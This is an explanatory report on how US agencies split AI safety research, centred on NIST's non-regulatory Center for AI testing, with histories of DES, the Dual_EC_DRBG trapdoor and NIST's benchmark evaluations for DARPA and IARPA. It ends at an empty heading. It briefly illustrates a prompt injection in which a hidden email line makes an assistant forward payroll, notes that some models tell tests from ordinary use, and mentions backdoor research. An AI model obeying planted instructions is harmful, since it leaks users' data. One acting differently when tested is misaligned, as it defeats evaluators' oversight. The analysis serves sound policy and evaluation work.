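# How the United States divides AI safety research between mission agencies and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

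## The agencies and their mandates

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail, how people misuse or attack them, and how to limit the harm. No single US agency is in charge of it. Congress and successive presidents created the government's research agencies for other purposes, and each came to AI with questions from its own work. A mission agency does or pays for research to serve its own task, such as defence or nuclear security, so it needs to know whether an AI system will work reliably in that task. By contrast, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, develops measurement methods for others to use. A small unit within NIST, which the Biden administration began setting up in 2023, tests some of the most capable AI models.

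### Who pays, who does the work, who judges it

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research into new military technology and answers to the Secretary of Defense. It has no laboratories of its own. A programme manager, who serves for a few years, sets a technical goal, picks teams from universities and companies (the "performers") and closes the programme on a fixed date. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies and answers to the Director of National Intelligence. Both check their performers' progress, but neither decides whether anyone may use the result. Another agency has to take over the finished method, a step that officials call transition and that does not always happen.

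The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified and military networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, though the Director of National Intelligence sets priorities for its intelligence work. It does much of its research itself, largely in secret. Since June 2026, it has also helped assess commercial AI. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director designates models with advanced cyber capabilities as "covered frontier models".

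The National Science Foundation (NSF) is an independent agency whose director the president appoints. It funds research but does not conduct it. Its page *Super Intelligence* describes the agency's mission as advancing science by funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators. The NSF evaluates these proposals with the help of outside reviewers, but evaluating AI models is not part of its work.

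The Department of Energy both funds and performs research. It owns 17 national laboratories, three of which are responsible for the design of the country's nuclear weapons. Staff at those three can judge whether a model gives away nuclear secrets, a question few others may lawfully examine. The department also runs the Genesis Mission, which is mainly a programme for using AI to speed up scientific discovery, rather than for studying whether AI is safe. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the mission as joining the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform.

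NIST answers to the Secretary of Commerce. Its roughly 3,400 employees do research in its laboratories on subjects from atomic clocks to fires in buildings. It also gives out some grants. Its evaluations are limited to running tests and publishing the scores.

The AI testing unit inside NIST mostly evaluates AI models. On the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST describes the unit as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it fails), focused mainly on cyber attack, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. Formally it answers to the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director, but Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials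 to move to White House* (2026) reported that two White House officials were helping to manage it by October 2026.

The unit began as the AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Reuters was using by 12 October. Below, "the Center" refers to the unit under any of its three names.

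The newest name follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order's term covers whatever the existing statute defines as AI, which could include a spam filter. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Usage is still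 uneven. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on a draft about "SI-Driven Uplift", while another of its recent notices had "Artificial Intelligence" in the title. The statutes still use "artificial intelligence", as does this report except in official names.

### What the law asks of NIST

In an Act of 3 March 1901, Congress turned the Office of Standard Weights and Measures into the National Bureau of Standards, which kept the country's reference measures so that others could check their own against them. In 1988 Congress renamed the bureau NIST and restated its purpose in the U.S. Code as making American industry more competitive while remaining the lead national laboratory for measurement. Public safety is also included there as one of the things that depend on good measurement. NIST therefore studies safety under a mandate that is primarily about helping industry.

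The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which President Clinton signed in March 1996, determines where the government gets its technical standards. The Department of Energy's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* describes the Act as continuing a shift that began in the 1980s, from writing standards in-house to using those written by others. Agencies must generally use voluntary consensus standards. Companies, governments and experts agree on these standards in open bodies, and the standards bind nobody until a law or contract adopts them. Agencies must also consult these bodies and, where it serves the public interest and their own missions, take part in them. The U.S. Congress's *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act* (2014), the text as amended, lets an agency use another standard if the consensus one would conflict with the law or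 be impractical. The agency's head must then explain the choice to the White House budget office.

The Act gave NIST the job of coordinating how federal agencies use private-sector standards and of cutting needless duplication in conformity assessment, the checking of products against a standard. This arrangement is a little awkward for AI safety, because a department that wants its suppliers to pass a safety test should first look for a standard that an outside body has already agreed on, and there may well be none for a new kind of AI system.

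NIST's specific AI duties come from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defence bill that became law on 1 January 2021. Congress separated what NIST "shall" do from what its director "may" do. NIST must advance frameworks and guidelines for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for bias testing, and take part in developing AI standards. It also had to work with the NSF, the Energy Department and others to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks within two years, and it released the framework in January 2023. Research on whether AI systems can withstand "unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks" is optional, as are benchmarks, methods of auditing, and testbeds for studying how AI systems break down or come under attack, which Congress added in 2022. NIST could therefore cut back much of what people ordinarily call AI safety research without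 breaking this law.

The funding is also conditional, because Congress must appropriate the money separately after authorising it. In the Act, Congress authorised $64 million for the AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising by about a tenth each year to $93.7 million in 2025, for a total of about $391 million. The Act's schedule ends with 2025.

### What "non-regulatory" permits and forbids

NIST is a non-regulatory agency. The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) allows it to develop methods for testing systems, including the government's own, advise government and industry on technical problems, sign research agreements and help to establish voluntary standards. It can publish a finding that a named model failed a test, but it cannot force an AI company to hand over a model, repair a flaw or delay a release, and it cannot fine a company that refuses. The AI risk framework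 is voluntary and must not require particular technology products or services.

AI companies lack a legal protection that would matter a good deal to them. Since 2014 the law has barred federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company using information the company gave NIST for NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The bar covers only that programme, and the section on AI has no similar rule. A developer that lets the Center see an unreleased model therefore has to rely on the terms of its agreement and on general trade secret law.

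Other officials and legislatures can make NIST's work binding. The Secretary of Commerce can make NIST's computer security standards compulsory for federal agencies. For AI, Representative Ted Lieu of California has proposed a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), which would impose a requirement that NIST cannot impose itself. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, describes how state legislatures give voluntary frameworks such as NIST's legal weight by pointing companies towards them.

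### Five activities that are easy to confuse

NIST lists fundamental research, benchmarks and technical standards among its AI activities, and public discussion tends to treat these and official approval as the same thing. An example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an office uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send files. An attacker sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the payroll. The assistant treats the instruction as if it came from its user and forwards the payroll.

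Language models take in instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, and it is not obvious that any training method can reliably keep the two apart. Basic research on this problem suits NSF grants to universities, because nobody can promise a useful answer by a given date. DARPA would get involved if the armed forces needed a defence and a programme manager could state a goal that teams might reach in a few years.

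Measurement science, NIST's specialty, involves finding a number to describe the weakness and working out how far to trust it. One difficulty is that the number depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If the hidden line works with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2 per cent and *k* at 50, that is about 64 per cent, so two laboratories could report 2 per cent and 64 per cent for the same assistant and both be right. Small samples are another difficulty. If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. NIST's AI 800-3 therefore urges evaluators to use an explicit statistical model when they analyse their results.

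Evaluation applies the measure to a particular model. It produces a finding such as "this version forwarded the file in 31 of 1,000 attempts", which may go out of date with the next update. The Center is the natural agency to test a commercial model against unclassified attacks. In April 2026, for instance, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The NSA would do the work if the attack techniques were secret, and an Energy Department laboratory would do it if the file held nuclear weapons data.

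In standard setting, people who disagree settle on a common rule. The rule might require tests with a fixed set of attacks, 50 attempts at each, and human confirmation before any file is sent outside the organization. This involves science but also bargaining, since a strict rule costs some companies more than others. A voluntary consensus body would make the final decision. NIST would send experts, supply the measurement methods and coordinate the participating federal agencies.

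Approval for use applies to a particular job. A weakness that hardly matters in a tool for summarising public news could be intolerable in one with access to intelligence files, even if both use the same model. The agency that will run the system has to decide whether to approve it, because that agency will bear the consequences. In the armed forces, the decision draws on test and evaluation, the formal process for judging whether a whole system works in its intended use. Private companies decide for themselves in most cases. Some uses, such as medical devices, have their own regulators, but as of December 2026 no federal statute required approval before a company released a general-purpose model.

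Officials also blur these distinctions. In May 2025 remarks reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Lutnick presented the Center as a place to ask, "Is this a safe model?" An evaluation can show how often a model fails under stated conditions, but whether that failure rate is safe enough depends on where someone plans to deploy the model, which the Center generally does not know.

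### Is a non-regulator a good home for safety research?

In the same remarks, Lutnick added "we're not going to regulate it", and that promise is central to the case for putting safety research at NIST. Companies hold most of what a tester needs, including unreleased models, versions without the usual safeguards and records of past failures. Showing these to a regulator may give it evidence for a fine. A company's lawyers have less reason to object to sharing them with a laboratory that cannot fine anyone. Congress apparently accepted this reasoning in 2014, when it barred regulators from using the cyber information that companies share with NIST to regulate those companies.

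The other argument for NIST is that its results are easier to trust. It has no AI product to sell, and unlike a mission agency, it has not usually paid for the system it is testing or planned an operation around it. A company that dislikes its score may still accept that NIST had no reason to mark it down.

The United States has no regulator of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it is difficult to say how much more companies share with the Center than they would with a regulator. Because sharing is voluntary, a company can refuse a test, delay it until after the release, or limit what the testers see. Companies with the most worrying results presumably have the strongest reasons to do so, in which case the published evaluations would make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

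Funding is another difficulty. Even the most Congress authorised for a single year, $93.7 million, was meant to cover all of NIST's AI work, from bias testing to computer chips. Evaluating frontier models requires engineers whom the companies being tested would also like to hire, and a lot of computing power.

The Center is also open to political direction. The chapter of the U.S. Code on NIST, in the edition printed in August 2025, has no section on the Center, so a Commerce Secretary can rename it or rewrite its tasks by announcement. Its present tasks, as NIST lists them, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. These may be reasonable goals for a government, but they fit poorly with the role of neutral measurer, and foreign readers have some grounds for caution about the Center's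 reports on Chinese models.

These objections do not seem equally serious. A president can also put political pressure on the NSA or the Energy Department, so that problem is hardly unique to non-regulators, and a founding statute would probably protect the Center better than regulatory powers would. Congress could solve the budget problem in a single year. The lack of power to compel developers is more serious, but it counts against NIST only as long as no other body has that power. In other fields, measurement and enforcement are often divided between agencies. For example, NIST provides reference materials and methods for measuring pollutants, and the Environmental Protection Agency enforces the limits. In December 2026, no agency had that enforcement role for frontier AI, and no federal statute required a developer to let the Center test its model.

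## Computer security among NIST, the NSA and DARPA, 1965–2014

People who propose a division of labour for AI safety often model it on computer security. NIST, the NSA and DARPA have shared that field for about half a century, long enough to show how a standards laboratory like NIST fares when it depends on a secret agency like the NSA that knows more about the subject.

The Brooks Act of 1965 centralised the purchase of federal computers and gave the Commerce Department a part in setting standards for them. The National Bureau of Standards, which was renamed NIST in 1988, took on the standards work. Also in 1965, engineers at MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began building Multics, a system that let many people use one computer at once. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972) paid for MIT's share. Once strangers shared a computer, it had to keep them out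 of each other's files, and nobody was sure how to make it do so.

ARPA set up a task force on computer security in 1967 under Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation. The task force's 1970 report, classified at first, warned that existing technology could not secure a computer open to users without clearances. In the 1970s, DARPA funded work to improve security, including a secure version of the Unix operating system at UCLA and a study at the University of Southern California that sorted security flaws into recurring types.

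### The Data Encryption Standard

Encryption was harder for outsiders to work on, because almost everyone who understood it worked for the military or the intelligence agencies. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the cipher, the Bureau began a computer security project in 1972 and wanted a standard way to encrypt unclassified data. It intended to make every detail of the method public, so that secrecy would depend only on the key. The Bureau called for designs in May 1973, received nothing suitable and called again in August 1974. IBM then submitted a cipher derived from its earlier cipher Lucifer. The Bureau, which had already asked the NSA to help judge the entries, published IBM's design for comment in 1975, held two workshops on it in 1976 and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

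DES splits each 64-bit block in half and puts it through 16 rounds. In each round it mixes one half with part of the key, passes the result through eight substitution tables, known as S-boxes, and combines the output with the other half. Each table replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear, so without the tables an attacker could find the key by solving simultaneous equations.

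The NSA influenced both the key and the tables. Lucifer had used 128-bit keys and IBM first proposed 64 bits for the standard, but the final length was 56. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes individual assessments in which outside experts discuss this change. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote that the NSA had argued for the cut. Felten knew of no technical reason for it, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast. Steven Lipner of Microsoft thought the shorter key had made DES easier to build into the chips of the 1970s. Lipner was comparing it with Lucifer's 128 bits, however, so both could be right.

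A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and an attacker who tries them one by one will on average succeed halfway through. In 1977 the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a purpose-built machine costing $20 million could try them all in about a day. The Bureau replied that DES was adequate for its expected life and promised a review every five years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built such a machine for about $130,000, according to NIST. It tried more than 90 billion keys a second and took four and a half days on average to find the right one. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would have needed over three years on average to find a 64-bit key.

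At one of the 1976 workshops Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's design team, said he had changed the DES tables to meet a security requirement that was new to him. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the tables or hidden a trapdoor in them, a secret method that would let the agency read messages. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and uses the differences between the encrypted versions to work out the key. DES resisted this attack far better than similar ciphers did. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known of the attack in 1974, had designed the tables to withstand it and had kept quiet at the NSA's request. Lipner judges that IBM's original tables would have left Lucifer, despite its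 128-bit key, with significantly less than 56 bits of strength against anyone who knew the method.

The NSA had therefore strengthened one part of the cipher while weakening another. Outsiders could see the shorter key at once, but for about fifteen years they had no evidence that the agency had also strengthened the design. The Bureau's decision to publish the whole design probably did more good than anyone expected, because it gave university researchers a serious cipher to attack. Civilian cryptography developed largely around DES, and by the 1990s NIST could draw on a community of experts that had barely existed in 1973.

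### The contest over civilian computers

In 1984 President Reagan put the NSA in charge of computer security across the government through National Security Decision Directive 145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The directive made the NSA's director "National Manager", with authority to review and approve all standards in the field. The National Bureau of Standards could still issue security standards for federal computers, but only if they had been approved by a steering group of senior officials that did not include the Secretary of Commerce. The directive also covered unclassified information whose loss could harm national security.

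The directive was reasonable in some ways, since civilian agencies faced many of the same foreign spies as the armed forces and most of the government's experts were at the NSA. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office called it a positive step in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But "sensitive" could mean almost anything. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a critical history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes a second directive, from the national security adviser John Poindexter, that extended the NSA's authority to computers outside the government.

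Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments* (1994), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprints the text. Under the Act, the Bureau wrote the security standards for federal computers that held sensitive but unclassified information, while military and intelligence systems stayed outside its authority. The Bureau had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only where it judged them suitable. The Secretary of Commerce could make the standards binding on agencies. The president could overrule the Secretary, but had to do so personally and notify Congress.

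In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on how they would carry out the Act. It created a working group, with three members from each agency, to review NIST's planned security techniques before they became public and check that they were consistent with national security. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could appeal to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the dispute could then go to the president. NIST could not proceed with a disputed technique until the dispute was settled.

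Testifying to a House subcommittee for the General Accounting Office, Socolar objected in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) that this went beyond the consultative role Congress had intended for the NSA. It also allowed the president to stop a standard before publication without giving Congress the notice the Act required. NIST answered that the group would review only proposals for new research. Socolar pointed out that the NSA could still hold up a project NIST thought worthwhile.

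The NSA defended the early review by arguing that some techniques could thwart wiretaps and foreign intelligence work, and that an appeal after publication would come too late. The point about timing is true of encryption, because nobody can take back a strong cipher once it is public. But in making this argument, the agency also conceded that it sometimes wanted NIST's standards to be less secure than they could be.

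Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, give some evidence of what this meant in practice. NIST's members of the working group at first preferred RSA, a method that companies were already adopting and that could also exchange secret keys. NIST eventually chose an NSA design that could only sign, and most companies went on using RSA. The memorandum can't fully explain the NSA's influence, though. The Office of Technology Assessment also reports that the Bureau had dropped an earlier search for a public-key standard, begun in 1982, at the NSA's request, before any agreement spelled out the NSA's role.

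Resources were part of the reason. In 1988 the Bureau had $1.0 million and 17 staff for computer security. Its appropriation rose to $2.7 million the next year, and the staff soon roughly doubled. But from 1990 about 30 to 40 per cent of the money for this work came from other agencies, mostly the Defense Department. In 2010 a new memorandum replaced the 1989 one, keeping the early review but dropping the provision that froze NIST's work during a dispute.

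In 1988 DARPA, which took no part in these quarrels, filled a gap that both agencies had left. On 2 November a self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread through the internet and disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. System administrators had trouble telling one another how to stop it, partly because they had disconnected their machines from the network they normally used to communicate. Within weeks DARPA paid the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University to open the CERT Coordination Center. Its staff took reports of attacks at any hour, identified the flaws responsible, pressed software makers to fix them and published warnings, but had no power to compel anyone to act.

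### How laboratories test a cryptographic module

AI policy writers might most like to copy the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST set up in 1995 and runs with its Canadian counterparts. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that does the encrypting, such as a chip or a software library. NIST accredits private laboratories to test these modules rather than testing them itself, and the manufacturer picks a laboratory and pays it.

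The laboratory first tests the module's algorithms by feeding it a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the known correct answers. A cipher has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so a single wrong bit is a failure. The laboratory then checks the module against the current version of NIST's standard, FIPS 140, which has four levels of security. Testers examine, for instance, how the module stores and erases its keys, whether it checks itself when switched on and, at the higher levels, how it reacts when someone tries to open the casing. They send their report to the government's reviewers, who question anything unclear and then issue a certificate for that version of the module.

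Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified information must use validated modules, and the Defense Department's security rules extend this requirement to its contractors. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to pay for testing, even though NIST cannot order them to undergo it. The arrangement also lets NIST oversee far more testing than its staff could carry out.

However, a certificate shows only that a module does what the standard specifies, so it is of little help if the standard itself is bad.

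### An open competition and a suspect generator

By the mid-1990s DES needed a successor, and NIST chose one through a public competition. In 1997 it invited designs from around the world. It received 21 and published the 15 that met the entry requirements so that anyone could try to break them. The designers had a strong incentive to find flaws in their rivals' work. NIST narrowed the field to five in August 1999, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It issued the cipher in November 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows 2^72 times as many keys as DES.

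The NSA also reviewed the AES finalists, but nobody had to rely on its judgment. The federal government later approved AES for classified information, and it became the usual choice in industry worldwide.

NIST worked differently on random numbers. Encryption software makes keys from random numbers, and an attacker who can predict those numbers can usually read everything the keys protect. In 2006 NIST published four methods of generating them. The NSA had contributed two, including Dual_EC_DRBG, through an industry standards committee on which both agencies sat.

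Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number *s*, its internal state, and uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. To produce output, the generator adds together *s* copies of *Q*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point *sQ* and releases all but 16 of its bits. It then computes *sP* in the same way and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the new *s*. Working back from *sQ* to *s* is infeasible. But anyone who chose the points so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept the number *d*, can try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, recover *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, the horizontal coordinate of the result is the generator's next state. By checking the guesses against the next output, the holder of *d* can find the right one and then predict every number the generator produces.

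The NSA supplied *P* and *Q*. When a NIST employee asked in 2004 where they came from, a contractor replied that the NSA had said not to discuss it. Members of the industry committee knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible, and two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described it at a large conference in 2007. Others found that the output was slightly biased. Releasing fewer bits each time would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical, but the NSA said no change was needed, and NIST accepted this.

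NIST let users generate their own points, but its guidance discouraged this, and a module had to include the NSA's points to pass validation. More than 50 validated modules contained the generator. The testing programme made matters worse here, because careful laboratories were confirming that products had accurately copied the suspect part.

In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to put weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its recommendations. No public document proves that the NSA has *d*. In the assessments for the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, Felten thought a trapdoor highly likely, while Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm.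 Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, called NIST negligent but did not have enough evidence to say whether it was complicit. Felten seems right that intent matters less than it appears to, because a standard that might contain a trapdoor had already failed by giving people good reason not to use it.

NIST said its staff had asked whether they believed there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise anything that could have one. It said they had trusted the NSA, kept poor records of objections and been busy with the other three methods. NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time.

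In July 2014, the committee responded to these failures by recommending that NIST document its decisions openly, involve more academic and industry cryptographers, and hold competitions where appropriate. It also advised NIST to hire more technical staff so that NIST could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA, and the committee asked NIST's managers to seek changes wherever this requirement hindered independent work. The committee did not recommend ending the NSA's involvement. The agency had helped with DES and had found a flaw in an early NIST standard for checking that data had not changed. NIST began requiring standards to name the NSA if it had contributed to them.

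### How far the precedent fits AI

The NSA is in much the same position in AI as it was in cryptography, with expertise that outsiders cannot inspect and interests of its own. An intelligence agency would value a hidden way to make a widely used model leak its users' data, while those users would want the developer to fix it. The NSA also has a formal role in assessing commercial models under Executive Order 14409. If it declares a model dangerous or safe enough but keeps its reasons secret, outsiders will be unable to check the judgment, much as the critics of DES were in 1976. The advice could be excellent, as it was on the DES tables, or it could be like the advice on Dual_EC_DRBG. The committee's 2014 remedy therefore applies to AI with little change. NIST needs enough experts of its own to disagree with the NSA, and it needs to publish unclassified reasons for its decisions.

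Module validation is much harder to transfer, because nobody has agreed on a specification for a safe AI model. A laboratory can check whether a cipher's output is correct, but it can't check a requirement such as "does not help anyone build a weapon" in the same way, since people can phrase a request in endless ways and experts will disagree about which answers help. Testers can count failures on a sample of requests, but developers may train their models on similar requests, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Accredited laboratories could still check narrower features that have a specification. For the office assistant in the earlier example, they could check whether the surrounding software always requires human confirmation before sending a file.

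AI products also change too often. AES has not changed since 2001, so manufacturers and laboratories have had decades to get it right. Even so, validating a module takes months and has often taken more than a year, and a manufacturer that changes the relevant code may have to go back to the laboratory. AI developers replace their leading models every few months and adjust them in between. If validating them took as long, many certificates would cover models that nobody used any more. Faster testing would help, but an AI programme would probably have to certify how a company tests and monitors its models as well as the models themselves.

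The biggest difference between cryptography and frontier AI may be who has the expertise. In 1973 the NSA had most of the expertise in cryptography, with IBM some way behind. By 1997 university cryptographers knew enough to make an open competition possible, because a cipher fits into a few pages and anyone with the training can attack it. In frontier AI, the developers have most of the experts and computing power, and several of the leading ones keep their models' internal workings secret. Outsiders can study the models that companies release for download, but they also need to examine those they don't. NIST went wrong on Dual_EC_DRBG by deferring to the NSA, which knew the most and had something to gain. In AI, the organisation in that position will often be the company whose model is being tested, so independence from the NSA would not be enough.

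DARPA's 1988 contribution, the CERT Coordination Center, looks easier to copy because it needed only reports of what had gone wrong and people able to investigate them, not a definition of a secure computer. A similar centre for AI could begin with the failures that companies and users already see, but those failures would be harder to fix. A software maker can usually correct a faulty line of code once someone finds it, whereas AI developers often cannot reliably remove an unwanted behaviour from a model without leaving traces of it or damaging something else.

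## NIST as evaluator of DARPA and IARPA research, 1987–2026

While NIST was struggling to stay independent of the NSA on encryption, it worked much more easily with DARPA on speech recognition. DARPA paid companies and universities to build systems that turn speech into text. NIST, which did not compete for this money, designed the tests and compared the results. Researchers call this arrangement the common-task method, and DARPA and IARPA have since used it for search, translation, video and many other technologies.

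Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that the AI boom of the late 1970s soon gave way to a long slump. Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. In Church and Hestness's view, no programme without that emphasis could have won American funding at the time.

### How the speech tests worked

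The first round of speech recognition tests took place in March 1987. Pallett, who worked at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), describes it and later rounds in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. Every team had the same task of transcribing spoken questions and commands about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN, a DARPA contractor, wrote the 2,800 sentences, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them aloud.

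The teams trained their systems on a shared part of the recordings. For each round of testing, the Bureau picked mostly sentences it had not used before, and it held back another set for later years. In October 1987 it also reused 40 sentences that had caused BBN's system trouble in March, hoping to show progress. The June 1988 test had 300 sentences, 25 from each of 12 speakers. Eight of those speakers also appeared in recordings that teams might have used for training, which would have given an unfair advantage to systems meant to recognize new speakers. The researchers therefore agreed on a standard training set of recordings from 72 other people.

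The Bureau then sent out the test recordings with its scoring software. Each team ran its system and reported the results at a DARPA meeting, where rival teams could learn how it had achieved them. Later, NIST collected the systems' output and did the scoring itself.

BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words while the official transcript had it as one, so scoring could count a correct answer as an error. The Bureau set one spelling for every word and wrote a single scoring program that used the best features of the laboratories' own programs.

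The main measure was the word error rate:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of substitutions (wrong words), *D* the number of deletions (missing words), *I* the number of insertions (extra words) and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript, or reference. Suppose the ten-word reference is "list the ships that left port before noon on Monday" and the system produces "list ships that left the port before new on Monday". The system has left out one "the", added another and replaced "noon" with "new". Those three errors give an error rate of 30 per cent, even though the system got eight of the ten words right.

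Insertions can push the error rate above 100 per cent. The typical figures Pallett gives for the best systems of October 1987 add up to 6.5 per cent. Without a grammar to limit which words could follow one another, the worst figures add up to about 155 per cent. At that level the measure became unreliable, because the scoring program looked for the alignment of the two texts with the lowest total penalty and often matched words by accident. Pallett reports a simulation in which the true error rate works out at about 181 per cent and the program's estimate at about 154. The difference was tiny for good systems.

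As the systems improved, DARPA and NIST moved to harder material, so error rates from different years are often not comparable. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported a lowest error rate of 13.5 per cent on radio and television news, down from 16.2 per cent a year earlier. The 13.5 per cent rate is about double the best rate of 1987, when systems only had to recognise a small vocabulary read aloud. By 2008 NIST's *Benchmark Tests* also listed continuing evaluations of speaker recognition, language recognition and machine translation.

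### Searching a million documents

In 1990 DARPA asked NIST to assemble about a million full-text documents for research on searching text. NIST says this collection was 100 times larger than any other public one. It served TIPSTER, a DARPA programme on handling large amounts of text, and in November 1992 it became the basis of the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). Harman reports in *Overview of TREC-1* that 25 groups took part. They searched two gigabytes of text for documents on 50 topics. Groups without DARPA money could enter, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*.

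NIST pooled the documents that the systems ranked highest and had people judge only those, because nobody could read a million documents 50 times to find out which ones each system should have returned. It counted any document outside the pool as irrelevant. This works well as long as the competing systems differ enough to find most of the relevant documents between them, but it can penalise a new kind of system that finds relevant documents the others all missed.

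Search became about twice as effective in TREC's first six years, according to NIST's *About TREC*. A search that once put three good documents in its top ten would typically put six there by the end of that period. NIST also commissioned *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which it quotes as estimating that each dollar NIST and its partners invested produced at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers. That estimate leaves out benefits to people who use search engines, so the full return may have been much higher.

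### Faces and security cameras

From 1993 to 1997 the Defense Department's counterdrug office, working through DARPA, funded the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET). The programme collected 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people, and the Army Research Laboratory ran its tests. NIST later took over the photographs and the testing. From 2000 this testing included commercial products, in the Face Recognition Vendor Tests.

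A system that checks whether two photographs show the same person can accept an impostor or reject a genuine match, and adjusting it to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Testers therefore fix one error rate and compare systems on the other. When set to accept one impostor in 1,000, the best systems wrongly rejected 54 per cent of genuine matches in 1997, 20 per cent in 2002 and 1 per cent in 2006. The 2006 test used much sharper photographs, so some of the improvement came from better cameras.

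NIST has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see. In 2019 NIST broke the results down by race, sex and age, and found that many algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people from some groups than from others. The overall scores had not shown these differences for years, and NIST could find them only because it had kept both the software and the photographs.

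IARPA took the same approach to security camera video in its DIVA programme. For the supporting tests, NIST ran the teams' systems on its own hardware, using video withheld from the teams. The systems had to find 37 kinds of activity in footage where often nothing happened. NIST has also scored entries in TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden backdoors in AI models.

In a later, looser version of the video test, participants downloaded the test videos, ran their systems on their own machines and uploaded the output. NIST (2024) reused the test set from four earlier contests, going back to 2022. Reusing the videos saves a lot of effort, but participants who can study them and submit repeatedly can gradually fit their systems to them, even without seeing the answers. A high place on that leaderboard is therefore weaker evidence than a score on videos the participants haven't seen.

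### Why rivals accepted the scores

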